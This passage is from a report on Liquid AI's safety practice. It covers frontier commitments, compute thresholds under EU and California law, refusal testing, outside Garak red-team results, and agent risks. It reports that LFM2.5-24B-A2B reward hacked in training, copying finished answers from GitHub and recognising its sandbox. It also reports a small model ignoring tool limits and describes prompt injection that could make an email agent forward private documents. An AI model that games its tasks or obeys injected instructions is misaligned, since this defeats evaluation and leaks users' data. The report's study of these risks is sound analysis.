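Liquid AI could argue from this that a list of forbidden uses would bind only people who obey rules anyway. The argument has some force for fraud and malware, which are already illegal, but less for the bedside device, because the start-up making it is trying to obey the rules. If the licence required evidence of testing before any high-risk use, the start-up's lawyers, investors and insurers would probably insist on having that evidence. Liquid AI already relies on this kind of compliance for its revenue limit, which is just as hard to monitor on a customer's own computers. It could add a similar condition for high-risk uses, though careful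 users would have some extra paperwork and Liquid AI might lose some customers to models under plain Apache 2.0.

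## Formal safety commitments compared with those of other AI developers

Many AI developers have made promises about their own conduct, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, in addition to the licences and usage policies that bind their users. Liquid AI is not on the main public lists of companies that have made such promises, although most of the promises suit developers of much larger models.

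### Voluntary commitments

The best-known commitments date from the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to be open about their approach to safety and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. Others joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the latest additions on 7 February 2025.

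The signatories also promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. A framework lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what the developer will do if a model has them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks published frameworks on its page *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A search of a December 2025 copy found 20 companies but not Liquid AI. The page tracks the Seoul signatories, so it could miss a framework that another company published.

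Liquid AI had publicly launched less than six months before the summit and had not yet released a commercial model, so its absence from the first 16 is unsurprising. But the later list includes Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, so a company didn't have to be large to join. It also includes Samsung, which has published a safety framework specifically for AI on devices. This suggests that such documents can make sense for more than giant models in data centres.

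The European Union has a separate, voluntary code for makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Signing it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), in a copy from 9 September 2026, lists 21 full signatories and does not list Liquid AI. The company may have signed since then, because the Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline.

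Liquid AI has not signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing would commit it mainly to the chapters on transparency and copyright, which apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Meta has not signed either, but Pleias, a small French developer of open models, has.

The table combines METR's page from December 2025 with the Commission's list from September 2026.

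| Developer | Seoul commitments | Published safety framework | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid AI | None found | None found | None found |
| Anthropic | Yes | Responsible Scaling Policy | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Preparedness Framework | Signed |
| Google | Yes | Frontier Safety Framework | Signed |
| Microsoft | Yes | Frontier Governance Framework | Signed |
| IBM | Yes | Only a summary of existing practices | Signed |
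| Mistral | Yes | Not yet | Signed |
| Samsung | Yes | On-device AI Safety Framework | Not listed |

A framework also takes work to maintain. By 19 November 2026, Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its policy, the fifth version that year, according to METR's *Published company policies*. A company of Liquid AI's size would struggle to keep up that pace. METR's sample framework for "pre-frontier" developers would be a more realistic starting point.

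### Which laws apply

Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, to decide which developers face the strictest rules. A common estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Liquid AI trained the LFM3 text model, with its 1.7 billion parameters, on 22 trillion tokens:

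6 × 1.7 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The same sum works for the company's other models. For LFM2.5-24B-A2B, only the 2 billion active parameters count.

| Model | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 11 trillion | 0.8 × 10²³ | 0.8% |
| LFM2-2.6B | 11 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 1.7% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 2.2% |
| LFM2.5-24B-A2B | 33 trillion | 4.0 × 10²³ | 4.0% |

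These are rough figures for the main training run. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned from example answers, used another 1.75 trillion tokens, adding about 8% to LFM3's total. Reinforcement learning adds more.

Guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language. LFM3 and LFM2.5-24B-A2B are above that threshold, while LFM2-1.2B is slightly below it. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" only if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of models in that category must test for and reduce serious dangers. LFM3 would have needed about 45 times as much compute to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if the compute estimate for LFM2.5-24B-A2B included all 24 billion parameters, it would be less than half that threshold.

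California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 450 times the compute used to train LFM3. It requires developers to publish a safety framework only if they also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. By these thresholds, neither law requires Liquid AI to have a frontier safety framework.

The ordinary EU duties for general-purpose models are relevant to Liquid AI. A developer has to prepare technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The AI Act waives the first two duties for models under a free and open-source licence. The LFM Open License very probably doesn't qualify, because of its revenue limit on free commercial use.

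Losing the open-source exemption mostly affects regulators and business customers. Liquid AI would have to have a copyright policy and publish a data summary even if it dropped the revenue limit, because those duties also apply to open-source models.

The *LFM2 Technical Report* contains some of the information that the European Commission's template for training-data summaries requires. It reports that the pre-training data for most LFM2 models is about 75% English text, 20% text in other languages and 5% code, and it groups 67 sources of fine-tuning examples by type. The template also requires other details, including the names of large public datasets and the websites from which a developer took the most text. A European business that plans to build on LFM3 could ask Liquid AI for its summary.

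### Safety training and refusal tests

A developer can do good safety work without signing a formal commitment, and the LFM2 report is the best place to look for evidence of such work at Liquid AI. After pre-training, the engineers mainly aimed to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and to improve skills such as using software tools. The report's list of fine-tuning data has categories for mathematics, long documents and real-world chats, but none for handling harmful requests.

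The engineers also removed examples that contained refusals or unhelpful answers. They had good reason to, since a small model that learns to refuse too readily may turn down harmless requests. But unless the filter kept appropriate refusals, it also removed examples of a model declining to help with a crime. Later in training, the engineers filtered out some "potential undesirable behavior modes" but did not specify which. They also screened some of the image data for unsafe content and removed about 0.1% of that data.

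The main text of the report has one refusal test, AdvBench, and it covers only the audio model. The test consists of plainly harmful spoken requests. LFM2-Audio scored 98.85 out of 100, compared with 88.46 for the larger Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and 44.23 for Moshi. This good result suggests that filtering out refusals didn't leave the model unable to refuse. The test doesn't measure how the model responds when someone disguises a request or keeps pushing after a refusal. The 12 tests for the text models cover knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and languages. The limitations section discusses hardware, model size and weaker languages, but not misuse.

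Liquid AI has been more open about a problem in a newer model. While training LFM2.5-24B-A2B, the company caught it reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the intended task. The model searched a software project's history and sites such as GitHub for finished answers. It also identified its environment as a sandbox, a closed test environment. The engineers thought the behaviour might have come from similar patterns in the training data, and they tightened the sandboxes in response.

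Publishing this was useful because customers will run the model as an agent that can search files and websites. Tighter sandboxes make the test scores more trustworthy and stop training from rewarding that trick. But the finished model could still look for shortcuts on a customer's computer, where it may have much wider access.

### What outside testers found

Anyone can test an open-weight model without its maker's permission. AVID, a public database of AI flaws, has results for LFM2-24B-A2B, the predecessor of LFM2.5-24B-A2B. The results come from Garak, a free program that sends a model large numbers of known attacks and scores the replies automatically.

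The model did very well on some tests. AVID (2026) reported on 16 March 2026 that the model avoided continuing offensive phrases in 255 of 256 attempts. The model also passed 167 of 168 attempts in AVID's test of instructions hidden inside other text, and 105 of 120 in its test of requests for malicious code.

Other results were poor. In AVID's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to try to replace the model's original instructions, the model passed only 35 of 256 attempts. In its test of a well-known jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model break its rules, the model passed 10 of 127.

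The injection result deserves more weight than the jailbreak result. Garak's injection test checks whether the attacker's chosen phrase appears in the reply, so there is little doubt about whether an attack succeeded. Its jailbreak test counts any reply without a typical refusal as a failure, even if the reply is harmless. Both results are for an older model, which Liquid AI has since retrained extensively.

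Gouru (2026), in *1,299 Security Tests Against a 350M Language Model*, reported a similar weakness in a much smaller model, LFM2.5-350M, which failed 329 of 985 tests and often ignored limits on which tools it could use.

Other developers' small models have this problem too. In *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, Yi, Cong and colleagues tested 13 small language models and found that most were quite susceptible to jailbreaks and some complied even with direct harmful requests. A buyer who rejects an LFM for this reason may therefore find the same problem in its replacement.

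### Reliability, privacy and moderation tools

Some of Liquid AI's other work relates to safety more loosely. Its *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published on 7 July 2026, introduced Antidoom, a method to reduce "doom loops", in which a model repeats the same passage until it reaches its length limit. Small reasoning models are especially prone to this on hard problems. Despite its name, the method is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

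The engineers first collected answers in which a passage repeated at least four times. They then found the token that began the first repeat, which was often an ordinary word such as "So" or "Wait". Finally, they trained the model to prefer up to 20 other plausible tokens at that point, while changing as little else as possible. On difficult mathematics and coding prompts, an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B got stuck in 10.2% of its answers before this training and 1.4% afterwards.

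Antidoom makes a model more reliable, since an agent caught in a loop drains the battery without finishing its task, but it doesn't make the model more likely to refuse requests for help with fraud.

For privacy, Liquid AI offers LFM2-350M-PII-Extract-JP, which finds personal information in Japanese text. An application could use it to hide names and addresses before sending a document to the cloud, much like the filter Hasani described. Someone with a stolen archive could also use it to collect the names and addresses in it.

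The d1 decision models are closer to a defence against misuse. Liquid AI sells them for sorting, scoring and moderating text and images. A d1 model gives each possible answer a calibrated probability, so answers given 90% should be right about nine times in ten. The open version, d1-3B, responds in under 50 milliseconds on every device the company measured, so an application could check each message without sending it to a server.

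This partly solves the problem that nobody monitors a model running on a device. But the application's developer has to install the check and decide how strict to make it, so a person who downloads LFM3 to write phishing messages can leave it out.

### Other developers' open models

Liquid AI compares LFM2's performance with that of Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4.0, so comparing the three developers' safety work is also reasonable. Gemma, Granite and Microsoft's Phi are a fairer standard for LFM2 than the largest models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

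In the safety section of its March 2025 technical report on Gemma 3, Google says it tested the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and judged it to be low. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that a team attacked its Phi-3 models, engineers trained the models on the failures, and the team attacked them again. When IBM released Granite 4.0 in October 2025, it had outside certification of how it manages AI development and was paying people to report flaws. IBM also publishes Granite Guardian, a set of models that check prompts and answers for harm.

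Refusal and jailbreak tests take few resources to run on a model of this size, as Gouru's one-person project shows, and Liquid AI already tests its models on dozens of other skills. Google, Microsoft and IBM do have far more staff and money, and their tests don't prove that their models are safe.

OpenAI did a more thorough check of its two open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. The smaller one is about the size of LFM2.5-24B-A2B. OpenAI trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out how capable an attacker could make it. It concluded that even this version fell short of the "high" capability level in its framework. For open weights, this kind of test matters more than an ordinary refusal test, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

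In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI also each agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test major new models before release. Such agreements are less necessary for models with open weights, which AVID and Gouru tested without special access. But both tested models that were already public, and a serious flaw found after release is already in every downloaded copy.

### How much should a small developer promise?

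Liquid AI has a good case for staying out of the frontier commitments. A person who wants help with a biological weapon can download much larger open models that contain far more knowledge than LFM3, so LFM3 adds very little to that danger. Testing for such capabilities takes specialists and money, and the company could probably prevent more harm by putting the same effort into reliability. The EU and California made a similar judgement when they set their thresholds far above Liquid AI's models.

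Compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, though. LFM3 scores 63% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. When researchers introduced GPQA in late 2023, their best result with GPT-4 was about 39%, even though outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 90 times LFM3's. LFM3 is still much weaker than GPT-4 in some respects, especially factual knowledge, and a test score isn't the same as practical skill. But a developer can't rely on low training compute to show that its next model will be harmless.

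Open release also makes mistakes more serious, because Liquid AI can't recall the weights. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, sets minimum practices even for narrow, lower-risk open models, such as music generators. These practices include looking for malicious uses before release and publishing test methods, results and limitations. They seem modest expectations for LFM3, because it is a general-purpose model.

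Agents pose the risks that need most attention. Liquid AI trained LFM2.5-24B-A2B inside programs such as OpenClaw, which let a model take actions on a computer, and it suggests customers could run dozens of LFM3 agents in the background. On Claw-Eval, a test of such work, LFM3 averaged 69% but completed only 51% of the tasks on all three attempts. An agent that sorts email reads messages from strangers, and one could contain instructions to forward private documents. Those documents could leak even though the model is small, runs locally and contains no information about weapons.

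A useful safety commitment for Liquid AI would look quite different from Anthropic's. The company could test every agent model for prompt injection and unauthorised tool use, publish the results with the weights, and state what failure rate would delay a release. It could repeat the tests on the compressed versions that people run on phones, since compression can change a model's behaviour. Customers would still need to limit what an agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve each message before the agent sends it.
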